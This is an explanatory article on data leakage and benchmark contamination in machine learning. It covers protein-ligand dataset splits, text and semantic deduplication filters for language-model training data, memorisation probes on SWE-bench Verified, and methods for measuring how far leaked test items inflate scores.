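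Li and colleagues' own split, LP-PDBBind, sets separate similarity limits for proteins and ligands. Protein similarity is the share of amino acids that match when two sequences are aligned, and no training protein may exceed 0.5 with any validation or test protein. Ligand similarity is twice the number of shared structural features divided by the total number in both molecules. If two ligands have 40 and 50 features and share 36, their similarity is 72/90, or 0.8. The ligand limit is 0.99, so the split excludes little more than identical ligands. They allow similar ligands because these can bind differently to different proteins, which a model should learn.

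Within each category of protein, Li and colleagues put five random complexes in the test set, then kept adding any complex with a protein similarity above 0.9 or a ligand similarity above 0.99 to one already there, until no more qualified. To validation they assigned complexes with a protein similarity above 0.5 to the test set, along with those complexes' own close relatives, and they put the rest in training. Validation therefore acts as a buffer between training and test. Finally, they discarded 648 training complexes whose ligands matched ones held out in other categories. This left 11,513 complexes for training, 2,422 for validation and 4,860 for testing.

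In *Improving generalisability of 3D binding affinity models in low data regimes*, Buhmann, Haddadin and colleagues (2024) checked the proteins' database identifiers and found that 3,526 of the 4,751 test structures in LP-PDBBind, short for "Leak Proof PDBBind", still shared a protein with the training set. One possible cause is that LP-PDBBind sets the similarity of proteins in different categories to zero, and takes the categories from keywords in each file. Two files that describe the same protein with different keywords could then be put in different categories and treated as unrelated.

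Buhmann and colleagues built a stricter split by holding out eight well-studied proteins, with 1,857 structures, and removing any other structure with a protein or ligand similarity above 0.5 to those held out. The training and test sets share no proteins, but the filter removed 5,431 of the other 16,453 structures, and the test set covers only eight proteins.

In *HonestAffinity*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained several models on LP-PDBBind and tested them on three subsets of its test set, CL1, CL2 and CL3. The full model uses features from a protein language model (a network trained on protein sequences) and a marker for the pocket where the ligand binds. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured binding strength, where 1 is perfect.

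| Test set | Complexes | Full model | Without language-model features | Without pocket marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 2,422 | 0.548 | 0.529 | 0.506 |
| CL1 | 4,286 | 0.507 | 0.531 | 0.525 |
| CL2 | 2,179 | 0.496 | 0.538 | 0.503 |
| CL3 | 1,348 | 0.433 | 0.497 | 0.455 |
| CASF-2016 (the standard test) | 285 | 0.747 | 0.713 | 0.685 |
| CASF-2016 without LP-PDBBind training items | 161 | 0.646 | 0.632 | 0.567 |

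In LP-PDBBind, CL1 to CL3 are levels of data quality. CL1 removes unusual molecules and faulty structures, CL2 also requires more reliable binding measurements, and CL3 keeps only the best structures. Wei and colleagues describe the levels as increasingly strict limits on similarity to the training data, but those limits are the same for all three. The full model's fall from 0.507 to 0.433 therefore does not show what happens as test proteins become less similar to those in the training data.

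They also conclude that the language-model features and the pocket marker help with familiar proteins and hurt with unfamiliar ones. The best model in the table does depend on the test set, but familiarity does not fully explain the pattern. LP-PDBBind's validation set meets the same similarity limits as its test set, and 150 of the 161 complexes in the last row come from those two sets, but the full model still scores highest in both rows.

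To show how scores change with similarity to the training set, the builder would need to find the most similar training complex for each test complex, sort the test set into bands by that similarity, and report a score for each band. This also avoids making the whole result depend on one cut-off.

### Whether copies belong in the test set

The main objection to removing copies is that real users may submit them, in which case a test without copies understates how well the model will work. Users of JsNice, for example, which restores variable names in scrambled JavaScript, keep submitting the same popular libraries. Allamanis measured an accuracy of 55.0% when the test set included files with copies in training, and 34.4% when those files were excluded. The tool's developers argued for training and testing it on every version of these libraries, and Allamanis agreed for that use. The 34.4%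 figure is the relevant one for restoring names in code the tool has never seen.

The objection also applies to *PhreshPhish*. A deployed detector will keep encountering sites built from known phishing kits, and recognising them is useful. Discarding the test pages most similar to the training data removes some of those easy cases, so the remaining test set measures how well a detector handles less familiar pages.

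However, an ordinary random split does not give an accurate score for these uses either. The share of copies in a mined dataset depends on how the program collected it and may differ from the share in what people submit. In the JavaScript collection, many near-duplicates are configuration files, which may be rare among JsNice submissions. A score of 55.0% could therefore be too high or too low even for users who submit copies.

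The better solution is to report separate scores for copies and new examples. Suppose a model gets 90% of copies and 35% of new examples right. If 60% of the submissions are copies, its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 35% = 68%. If only 10% are copies, it is 40.5%. Users can calculate the expected accuracy for the share of copies in their own work, which they can't do if the builder publishes only a combined score.

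Scoring copies and new examples separately also shows whether the model is needed. Allamanis recommends that every comparison include a simple method that memorises its training data. If that method does as well as the model on the copies, a lookup table could handle them, and the case for the more complex model depends on its score on new examples.

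## Keeping an existing benchmark out of new training data

The test set of a published benchmark is fixed, so the builder of a new training set can only remove overlapping training examples, not move them to the test side as they could when splitting their own dataset. They have to remove the overlap with every benchmark that developers are likely to test the model on.

### Filters for shared text

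Training sets for language models are so large that developers mostly use simple filters, which drop a training example if it shares a long enough run of text with a benchmark item. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) compares the filtering methods that developers have disclosed for nine language models. Eight of the nine descriptions mention only text matching. Google also mentions a semantic filter for Gemini 2.5 but does not explain how it works.

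OpenAI's filters for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are typical. The GPT-3 filter looked for 13-grams (runs of 13 words) shared between the training data and the benchmark, and the GPT-4 filter looked for shared strings of 50 characters.

Suppose a benchmark item reads, "Write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the largest sum of any run of neighbouring entries." If a website copies the item but changes "sum" to "total", the 13-gram filter finds the copy because the first 14 words are intact. If the website changes "returns" to "gives" instead, the filter misses the copy because only 11 words remain before the change and nine after it, so no 13 consecutive words match. The 50-character filter still catches that copy because the first 11 words take up 55 characters.

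| Text in the training data | 13-gram filter | 50-character filter |
|---|---|---|
| The item with "total" for "sum" | Catches it | Catches it |
| The item with "gives" for "returns" | Misses it | Catches it |
| An exact copy of another item, "Al has a cat and a dog. How many pets has he got?" | Catches it | Misses it (49 characters) |
| "Find the contiguous stretch of an integer array with the highest total." | Misses it | Misses it |

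These filters can also remove harmless text. The first 13 words of the example are a common way to start a programming exercise, so the 13-gram filter would drop an exercise that starts the same way but asks for the smallest entry. Requiring a longer match reduces such mistakes but misses more edited copies.

### The search of Olmo 3's training data

The last row of the table is a semantic duplicate. To measure how many of these remain after filtering, Spiesberger and colleagues chose Olmo 3, whose training data is public, and searched that data for duplicates of four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (programming contest problems), MuSR (murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles).

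The search had four steps:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like the image features described earlier. They did this for all of the finetuning data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total.
2. For each test item, find the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of the five training datasets, and take either the closest 100 or a random 100.
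3. Ask a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, whether each pair is a duplicate.
4. Have a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, recheck the pairs that the first one accepted.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the 468 CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem, but none for MuSR. One of the finetuning datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. A text filter would have caught exact copies, so the team probably had not filtered that dataset against ZebraLogic.

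Spiesberger and colleagues then ran standard filters on the CodeForces and MBPP pairs. No single filter removed more than about 6.5% of them.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character strings, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-grams, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
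| MinHash with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The combined figure for MBPP includes two methods designed for code, each of which removed about 0.2%. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, so many of the copies that were easiest to find were probably gone before the search began. The same methods might remove a larger share of unfiltered data.

To check the first judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. When the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Because the judge misses more duplicates than it wrongly accepts, and the search covered only part of the data, they regard 76% and 100% as lower bounds.

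That does not quite follow, because an item counts as duplicated if even one of its candidates is accepted. The judge wrongly accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. At that rate, an item with 100 unrelated candidates has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.955^100). The second judge will have removed some false alarms, but even a low remaining error rate matters with so many candidates.

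The MBPP result mostly holds despite this objection. About 90% of its items had a duplicate when the search considered only the closest matches, far more than false alarms could explain. For CodeForces, the share was 28% for the closest matches and reached 76% only when the search considered the top 100. Either real duplicates or false alarms would produce such a rise. The judge marked none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labelled sample as duplicates, but there were only 23 of them.

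### What training on the duplicates did

Next, Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether such duplicates raise scores. They split each benchmark in half, finetuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the "seen" items), and evaluated it on the original items of both halves. They also evaluated it on a control benchmark from a related field to see whether any improvement extended beyond the original benchmark.

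They used language models to produce the semantic duplicates. Each MuSR mystery comes from a tree of facts that leads to the culprit, so they could generate a new story from the same tree or change facts that do not affect the answer. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and produced new solutions, which they checked by running the benchmark's tests. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked reasoning for the training examples.

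| Benchmark | Trained on | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates, most altered | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates, reworded | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
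| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by more than 20 points on both halves, whether it trained on exact or semantic duplicates. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the seen items, while semantic duplicates helped with both halves. Semantic duplicates hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and a version with shuffled clues, new categories and new wording lowered the score to about 28%. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the test set.

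Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" if it extends to unseen items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

In these experiments, the model trained only on duplicates, so the team also tested a more realistic proportion. For MBPP, 40% of the texts in the most similar 0.1% were duplicates, which gives 0.4 × 0.001, or about 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR, which has no natural duplicates in the data. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary finetuning examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of the 125 seen items. For comparison, they trained other models on the original 10,000 examples and on a version with 500 exact copies.

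The table gives the accuracy on the unseen half after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Clean data | With exact copies | With semantic duplicates | Gain from semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 65.6% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

On the seen half, semantic duplicates added 13 to 17 points. All three gains on the unseen half are statistically significant, but Olmo 3's is fragile because its clean and contaminated versions scored about the same after five passes. The clean version then fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, which accounts for more than half of the final gap. These experiments also cover only finetuning, unlike those that vary the number of test-set copies in pretraining.

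### Whether the gains come from contamination

The results depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training problem as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. They had a language model sort 2,350 of the pairs by type.

| Relation between the two problems | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
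| Reworded | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Opposite question with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Training problem is more general | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The rows near the top are clearly contamination. Nearly verbatim CodeForces copies make up 15.3% of the pairs, but all the filters together removed only 10.87%, so some of those copies remained.

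The rows near the bottom are more debatable. One MBPP problem gives a string of 0s and 1s and asks for the largest amount by which the 0s outnumber the 1s in any part of it. Its supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of consecutive entries in a list. The two are equivalent if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1. For example, 100010 becomes −1, +1, +1, +1, −1, +1, and the largest sum is 3, from the three 0s in a row. But a model has to notice this equivalence to benefit from the training example, and the list problem is a standard textbook exercise. Another MBPP problem asks for the volume of a sphere, and its match is a one-line C function that gives the wrong volume because C rounds 4/3 down to 1. Someone could have written either match without copying MBPP.

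The gains on unseen items are even harder to call contamination. For an unseen mystery, a duplicate of some other mystery is just another puzzle of the same kind. A model that improves after training on similar puzzles has learned something about that kind of puzzle, even if it does not help elsewhere. In a shorter MuSR experiment with exact copies, the source of the worked reasoning also affected the results. Olmo 3 reached 87.1% with reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.5% with reasoning from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, which suggests it was partly learning a method.

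A direct test would train one model on duplicates of the seen half and another on the same number of new mysteries that match no test item. If both improved equally on the unseen half, duplication would not explain the gain. Spiesberger and colleagues instead trained on the most similar non-duplicate texts, which produced no clear gain on any benchmark. This is weak evidence about MuSR, because even these texts were not mysteries of that kind.

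The control benchmarks are also weak, as the paper acknowledges. Before finetuning, Olmo 3 scored 28% on MuSR's control, where guessing gives about 24%, so a flat score there may only mean that the test was too hard. ZebraLogic's control consists of science questions instead of logic puzzles. HumanEval is the best-matched control because, like MBPP, it consists of short Python exercises, and the gain did carry over to it. Its score rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP.

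Spiesberger and colleagues answer a broader version of this objection, that developers may want to train models on every common task so that little in normal use is unfamiliar. They accept this goal as legitimate, but argue that developers should then say openly that the test is no longer separate from the training data, and that being good at familiar problems may not be the same as coping with unfamiliar ones. This is a fair point about what a benchmark score means, but it does not show that the gains on unseen items are shallow.

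The "natural" rate is also uncertain. If each of MBPP's 257 test items had 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples, and no example duplicated more than one item, about 10% of the training data would be MBPP duplicates. Either many examples match several items, which is plausible for such simple exercises, or the estimate is too high. A rate from simple Python exercises also may not apply to murder mysteries. The gain of 10 to 11 points is good evidence of the effect of duplicates at the rate tested, but not of how much semantic duplicates inflate benchmark scores in general.

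Reworded and translated benchmark items are worth removing, since they add little that other training data could not. It makes more sense to keep different problems that use the same algorithm and report how many there are, because removing them all could stop the model from learning the algorithm. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting a control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

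Smaller classifiers trained on the judge's labels can do this filtering with less compute. On a sample where a quarter of the pairs were duplicates, the MBPP classifier found 125 of 140 duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of the 420 other pairs. But if only 4 in 10,000 pairs were duplicates, the same error rates would produce about 71 false alarms for every three or four duplicates found. The classifier is therefore useful only after an embedding search has narrowed the candidates.

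### Excluding a benchmark's repositories

Text filters are even less suited to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software-engineering agents (language models that can search a project's files, edit them and run tests). Its 500 tasks are a checked subset of SWE-bench, whose problems come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The fix, later versions of the same file and the project's release notes can all reveal the answer while sharing little text with the bug report.

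Builders of training data for these agents therefore exclude whole repositories, which works like a group split with a fixed test set. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a training set built from millions of pull requests, including 6 million from about 740,000 Python repositories. The builders removed every pull request from the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to a dataset of 100,000 programming tasks. The rule removes little data because it affects at most 12 repositories.

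However, excluding a repository by name does not remove copies of its code from other repositories. Forks of Django, one of the 12 projects, stay in the data, as do any Django files copied into other projects. A builder can find forks by comparing commit identifiers, because a fork keeps those of the original, and can find copied files by searching the remaining data for near-duplicates of the excluded code.

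Earlier training is harder to deal with, because filtering new data does not remove what a model has already learned. *daVinci-Dev* started from pretrained Qwen2.5 models, and Zhao and colleagues started from pretrained Qwen3 models. Outsiders cannot inspect the Qwen models' pretraining data, which may well include the 12 repositories.

Zhao and colleagues' model improved from 22% to 64% on SWE-bench Verified after finetuning on 71,498 examples of another model solving their tasks. Exposure before finetuning cannot alone explain the whole rise, because the model had the same exposure when it scored 22%. But finetuning may have taught it to make better use of what it had memorized, so the 64% could overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar projects.

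*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 software-engineering benchmarks with the public pretraining data of StarCoder, a code model. A MinHash search found about 6,700 possible duplicate pairs, and human annotators confirmed 1,950 of them. The leakage rate was 8.7% for SWE-bench and 10.6% for SWE-bench Verified (53 of its 500 tasks). According to the paper, one cause of high rates is overlap between the benchmarks' repositories and the pretraining data. StarCoder's data ends in 2022, so newer models may have been trained on more of the benchmark data.

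Zhou and colleagues found copies of only 4 of MBPP's 974 problems, a leakage rate of 0.4%, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates for every MBPP problem they tested. The two teams searched different data, but their methods probably explain most of the gap, so neither rate is very informative without the definition of a duplicate used. Zhou and colleagues' annotators saw only pairs with a Jaccard similarity above 0.7, which excluded pairs that solve the same problem in different words.

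### What models remember of SWE-bench Verified

When a model's pretraining data is secret, researchers can still test what it can reproduce. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a test and explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had created. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the task description word for word. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced Django's corrected rule for valid usernames.

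GPT-5 had access to the correct fix while asking the questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that the questions did not reveal too much. The test shows that all three models had trained on at least some of the tasks, but OpenAI gives only examples and does not report a leakage rate.

OpenAI's other reason was that many of the hidden tests are faulty. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some tests require a particular function name that the task description never mentions. Such faults increase the advantage a model gains from leakage, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an unmentioned parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included that Django had added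 this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of leakage using the same questioning. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, which is a problem of task quality rather than leakage.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how many SWE-bench Verified tasks each model has memorized. Human experts divided each bug report into pieces and showed them to the model one at a time, without giving it access to the project's files. After every round, they checked whether the model's answer contained task details they had not yet revealed. Each model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it reproduced parts of the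 actual fix or details of the tests.

The 65% figure may include some correct guesses. It counts cases where the model named the right file or function, which a model with good knowledge of Django could sometimes infer from the bug report. Running the same procedure on bugs reported after the model's release would show how often this happens. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the 18% figure.

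Chen and colleagues also tested whether models rely on prior knowledge of the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, without changing what the program does. Three models lost between 6.0 and 11.2 points on the full benchmark. A fourth, tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, lost 14.4 points.

For the three models tested on each change separately, rewording the bug reports lowered scores by at most 2 points, while renaming lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4. This suggests that familiarity with a project's names helps a model more than having seen the benchmark's wording, so a filter that removes only the wording would leave most of the advantage.

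Renaming might also make the code harder to understand. For example, `QuerySet`, a sensible name for a set of database queries, could become `LedgerSuite`. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes, which supports their explanation. However, the same model had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. A similar loss here would be only four or five tasks, so the sample is too small to rule it out.

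### Matching tasks for web agents

Agents that operate websites create another opening for leakage, because some of them look up records of earlier tasks while they work. A record that contains the solution to a test task can give away the answer even if the model never trained on it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FocusMem*, therefore filter both the training data and the records that the agent can retrieve. They exclude a record if it matches a test task in any of three ways:

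- It has the same task identifier.
- It belongs to the same annotated instance, which can catch one task stored under two identifiers.
- Its instruction has the same template once the program has replaced the specific details with blanks.

For example, "Find a blue jacket under $50" and "Find a green lamp under $30" both become "Find a [colour] [product] under [price]". The longest run of words they share is "Find a", so a 13-gram filter would not match them. Template matching removes the lamp task from the training data if the jacket task is in the test set. This is stricter than removing copies, because it also removes training tasks with exactly the same form as a test task.

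A reworded instruction can still get through. "Show me jackets in blue for less than $50" makes the same request with a different template. Zhang and colleagues also chose some of the stored tasks from the same websites as the test tasks, so their scores measure how well an agent handles new tasks on websites for which it may already have examples. To test an agent on unfamiliar websites, they would have to exclude every record from the test websites, much as coding datasets exclude whole repositories.

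## Measuring how much leakage raised a score

A lower score after cleaning does not by itself prove that leakage had raised the old one. Cleaning usually shrinks the training set, and a model with less data tends to do worse. Cleaning can also make the test harder, because the items people copy are often easy.

The data-centre hardware dataset described earlier has the second problem even without leakage. Lobandi and colleagues kept every known near-duplicate of a test image out of training. Their network still correctly classified 67.3% of the test images that have near-duplicates and 62.6% of the others, for an overall score of 64.3%. Deleting the first group would lower the score by 1.7 points, even though leakage had not inflated it.

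Measuring how much leakage raised a score requires knowing how the same model would have done on the same test items if its training data had been equally good but had contained no copies of them. Researchers have tried several methods, which differ in how many other explanations for a higher score they rule out.

### Comparing leaked and clean items in one run

The cheapest design needs no retraining. If p is the leakage rate, then

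score = p × (score on leaked items) + (1 − p) × (score on clean items).

If a score is an average over items, such as accuracy or error rate, anyone who knows the overall score, the leakage rate and the score on the leaked items can calculate the score on the rest.

In CIFAR-100, 8.91% of the test images have a copy in the training set. Barz and Denzler trained ResNet-110, a standard image network, and found an error rate of 26.05% on the whole test set but only 2.9% on the images with a copy. So

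26.05% = 0.0891 × 2.9% + 0.9109 × (clean error),

which gives a clean error of 28.3%. By this estimate, the copies improved the result by about 2.3 points.

The same trained network scored both groups of images, so the size of the training set cannot explain the difference. But the estimate assumes that the copied images would have been as hard as the others without their copies. The exact inflation is p times the difference between the leaked items' actual score and the score they would have had without copies. We can't measure that second score from a single run, but we can calculate an upper limit on the inflation. If a copy helps only with the item it duplicates, the inflation is at most 0.0891 × 97.1%, or 8.7 points, which assumes ResNet-110 would have failed on every copied image without its copy.

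### Replacing the copied test images

Barz and Denzler also built new test sets without the copies. To find the copies, they trained a small network on each dataset's own training images, including shifted and recoloured versions, so that its features would change little under such edits. For every test image, a program retrieved the training image with the closest features. One person then went through the pairs, starting with the most similar, and sorted them into four categories:

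- exact duplicates;
- near-duplicates, which come from the same camera shot but have been processed differently;
- very similar images, whose differences are visible only at a second glance;
- different images.

The annotator stopped after labeling 20 pairs in a row as "different". The first three categories all counted as duplicates, so some duplicates are pairs of separate photographs. The search found 891 test images in CIFAR-100 and 286 in CIFAR-10 with a counterpart in the training set.

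Barz and Denzler took the replacements from the collection of web pictures that CIFAR came from. They compared each candidate with its three nearest neighbours in the existing data and accepted it only if it duplicated none of them. They called the resulting test sets ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100. The training sets did not change, so they could evaluate the same trained network on both the old and new test sets. The table shows the error rates.

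| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91% | 6.43% | 27.82% | 31.34% |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 26.05% | 29.24% |
| WRN-28-10 | 3.89% | 4.25% | 18.95% | 21.48% |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90% | 4.20% | 18.62% | 21.02% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56% | 3.95% | 18.38% | 20.84% |
| PyramidNet-272 | 3.58% | 4.00% | 17.05% | 19.38% |

ResNet-110's error on ciFAIR-100 is 29.24%, almost one percentage point above the 28.3% from the formula. About 90% of the test images are the same as in CIFAR-100, so the replacements must be harder than average. The totals imply an error rate of about 38% on them. The effect is stronger in CIFAR-10, where ResNet-110 made no mistakes on the copied images. Removing those images would raise its error from 5.26% to only 5.42%, but its error on ciFAIR-10 is 5.77%. Most of the increase therefore comes from the replacements,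 about one in six of which the network misclassified.

The rule for accepting replacements is a likely cause, because an image is harder to classify when the training set contains nothing closely similar. The test images that had copies in the training set might have been just as hard without them, but only retraining with the copies removed could show this. The figures of 2.3 and 3.2 points for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 are therefore estimates of the inflation under different assumptions.

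The ranking of the networks stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only WRN and DenseNet, which had been 0.01 points apart, changed places. This may be because every network got nearly all the leaked images right. By the formula, each one's error would then be about (1 − p) times its clean error, and multiplying all the errors by the same factor doesn't change their order. The ranking could change if some models memorised the copies and others did not. All six networks were large enough to memorise the whole training set, and Barz and Denzler suggest that the duplicates may have kept smaller models, which generalise as well but memorise less, from being published.

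*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models. To control for difficulty, it compares a model's performance on each test item with its performance on a paraphrase. Because paraphrasing can make an item easier or harder, the method also subtracts the gap found for an uncontaminated model. Without that correction, it would have reported contamination on the HellaSwag benchmark where there was none.

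The paper tested the method on models with known contamination. The corrected gap was −0.012, practically zero, for models finetuned only on the legitimate training data, 0.187 for models finetuned on the test set, and −0.091 for models finetuned on paraphrases of the test items. The method therefore misses leaks of reworded items, which text filters also tend to miss.

### Retraining without the copies

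When a model is retrained without the copies and tested on the same items, differences in item difficulty can't explain a change in its score. The main alternative explanation is that the training set is smaller. A matched-size control tests for this by training a model with the same amount of other data removed instead, as in the malware-image experiments described earlier.

In their study of automatic caption graders, Zhang and colleagues combined such controls with a comparison within the test set. Two of the graders, Pearl and DENEB, have public training code. Pearl trains on Spica, which contains 68.4% of the Polaris test samples, and DENEB trains on Nebula, which contains 50.2%. The score is Kendall's τ. Among pairs of samples that people rated differently, τ is roughly the share that the grader puts in the same order as people did minus the share it puts in the opposite order. The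 figures below are multiplied by 100. Because τ depends on pairs of samples, the formula for averages does not apply to it.

The study divided the Polaris test samples into three groups. For "duplicated" samples, the training set contains the same image with the same caption. For "image only" samples, it contains the image with other captions, and for "unseen image" samples, it does not contain the image. For each group g, the gain from training on the released data instead of the deduplicated data is

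Δ(g) = τ(g, released) − τ(g, deduplicated),

and the part that is specific to the duplicates is

I = Δ(duplicated) − Δ(unseen image).

This is a difference-in-differences comparison. If removing data makes the model worse in general, both groups' scores fall and the drop cancels out. If the model had memorised the duplicates, only the first group's score falls.

Removing every rating of a duplicated pair cut Pearl's training samples by 13.7%. Averaged over three training runs, its score on the Polaris test set fell from 61.32 to 57.61. Training on the released data instead raised the score by 6.4 points on duplicated samples and 1.2 on unseen images, so the difference, I, was 5.2 points, with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 6.4. The 1.2 points were a general loss from deduplication. The released version also scored 1.1 points higher on Composite, an older benchmark with almost no duplicates in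 the training data, where memorisation could not have helped.

For the matched control, Zhang and colleagues kept the duplicates and removed the same number of similar samples that were not in any test set. The control was therefore as large as the deduplicated training set, so the amount of training data cannot explain the specific gain of 7.2 points (6.1 to 8.3).

Half the test samples were in DENEB's training data, with practically the same human ratings, but this leakage raised its score by only an estimated 0.3 points. The interval, from −0.1 to 0.8, includes zero and puts any inflation below one point.

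In the "image only" group, 84% of samples had the lowest possible rating, so most pairs were tied and τ could hardly change. Pearl's gain there was 0.1 points. Among the samples with higher ratings, the gain was 2.6 points, compared with 2.2 for unseen images and 6.9 for duplicated samples. There is no sign that shared images alone raised the score, but the test could have missed an effect of a few points.

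### Why Pearl gained and DENEB did not

Repetition is part of the explanation. Spica stores every rating separately, so a duplicated pair appeared 6.4 times on average in each of Pearl's passes through the data. It appeared only once in each of DENEB's passes because Nebula stores one average rating per pair.

Pearl's advantage also grew with training. On duplicated samples, the versions trained with the copies led the others by 2.5 points after the first pass and by 10.4 at the end, while on all other samples every version stayed within half a point of each other. DENEB's lead never exceeded 0.9 points. A training set that was better in general would be unlikely to produce a growing lead on just the duplicated samples. The inflation in any one published Pearl score also depends partly on chance, because the validation score used to decide when to stop training hardly changes between passes.

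How much leakage raises a score also depends on the type of model. Zhang and colleagues measured this without deduplication, using cross-fitting. They divided a training set's images into five parts and trained five models, each leaving out a different part, so that every image was used to train four of the models but not the fifth. The table shows how much higher τ was on duplicated samples for the models trained on them.

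| Training set and test set | Linear (ridge) regression | Three-layer network | Design of the grader Polos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spica, Polaris | 2.1 | 8.4 | not tested |
| Nebula, Polaris | 2.0 | 3.2 | not tested |
| Polaris, Spica | 3.2 | 10.7 | 6.3 |
| Polaris, Nebula | 5.6 | 21.4 | 10.9 |

On unseen images, the difference stayed within 0.4 points of zero, as it should. The comparison uses each of the four models separately, because averaging their predictions would raise τ even without leakage.

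A leakage rate alone can't show how much a score was inflated, because the same copies added 5.6 points to a linear model and 21.4 to a small network. Even the smaller effects matter when models score close together. Polos is trained on Polaris, which contains 24.4% of the Nebula test samples and 43.3% of the Spica test samples. Those copies add 1.7 points on Nebula and 2.5 on Spica to the scores of a model with Polos's design. On the three recent test sets, only one of the nine differences between Polos, DENEB and Pearl is statistically significant.

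*CleanScore* (2026) tested whether difference-in-differences ignores a general decline. It finetuned a language model on some benchmark questions and kept others as controls. The finetuning also made the model about nine points worse in general, but the measure showed no significant change on any set of questions that had not leaked. An earlier attempt on the ARC benchmark failed its own check because the measure, which should have risen by at least 0.05 on the exact wording used in training, came out at −0.220, so the results couldn't be used to judge leakage. A deliberate leak can test a method only if the researcher first confirms that the model learned from it.

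### Putting copies back

Lobandi and colleagues ran the experiment in reverse, adding the withheld near-duplicates to the training data, which raised the leakage rate from 0 to 37%. They added only 10,955 images to the 305,587 labelled hardware images already in training, so the larger training set is unlikely to explain any gain.

Leakage raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points overall, and from 67.3% to 67.6% on the 3,588 test images with a near-duplicate in the training set. Comparing leaked and clean test images within the leaky run would have greatly overstated this effect. The gap between them was 5.2 points (67.6% against 62.4%), but 4.7 points of it remained when the near-duplicates were withheld from training.

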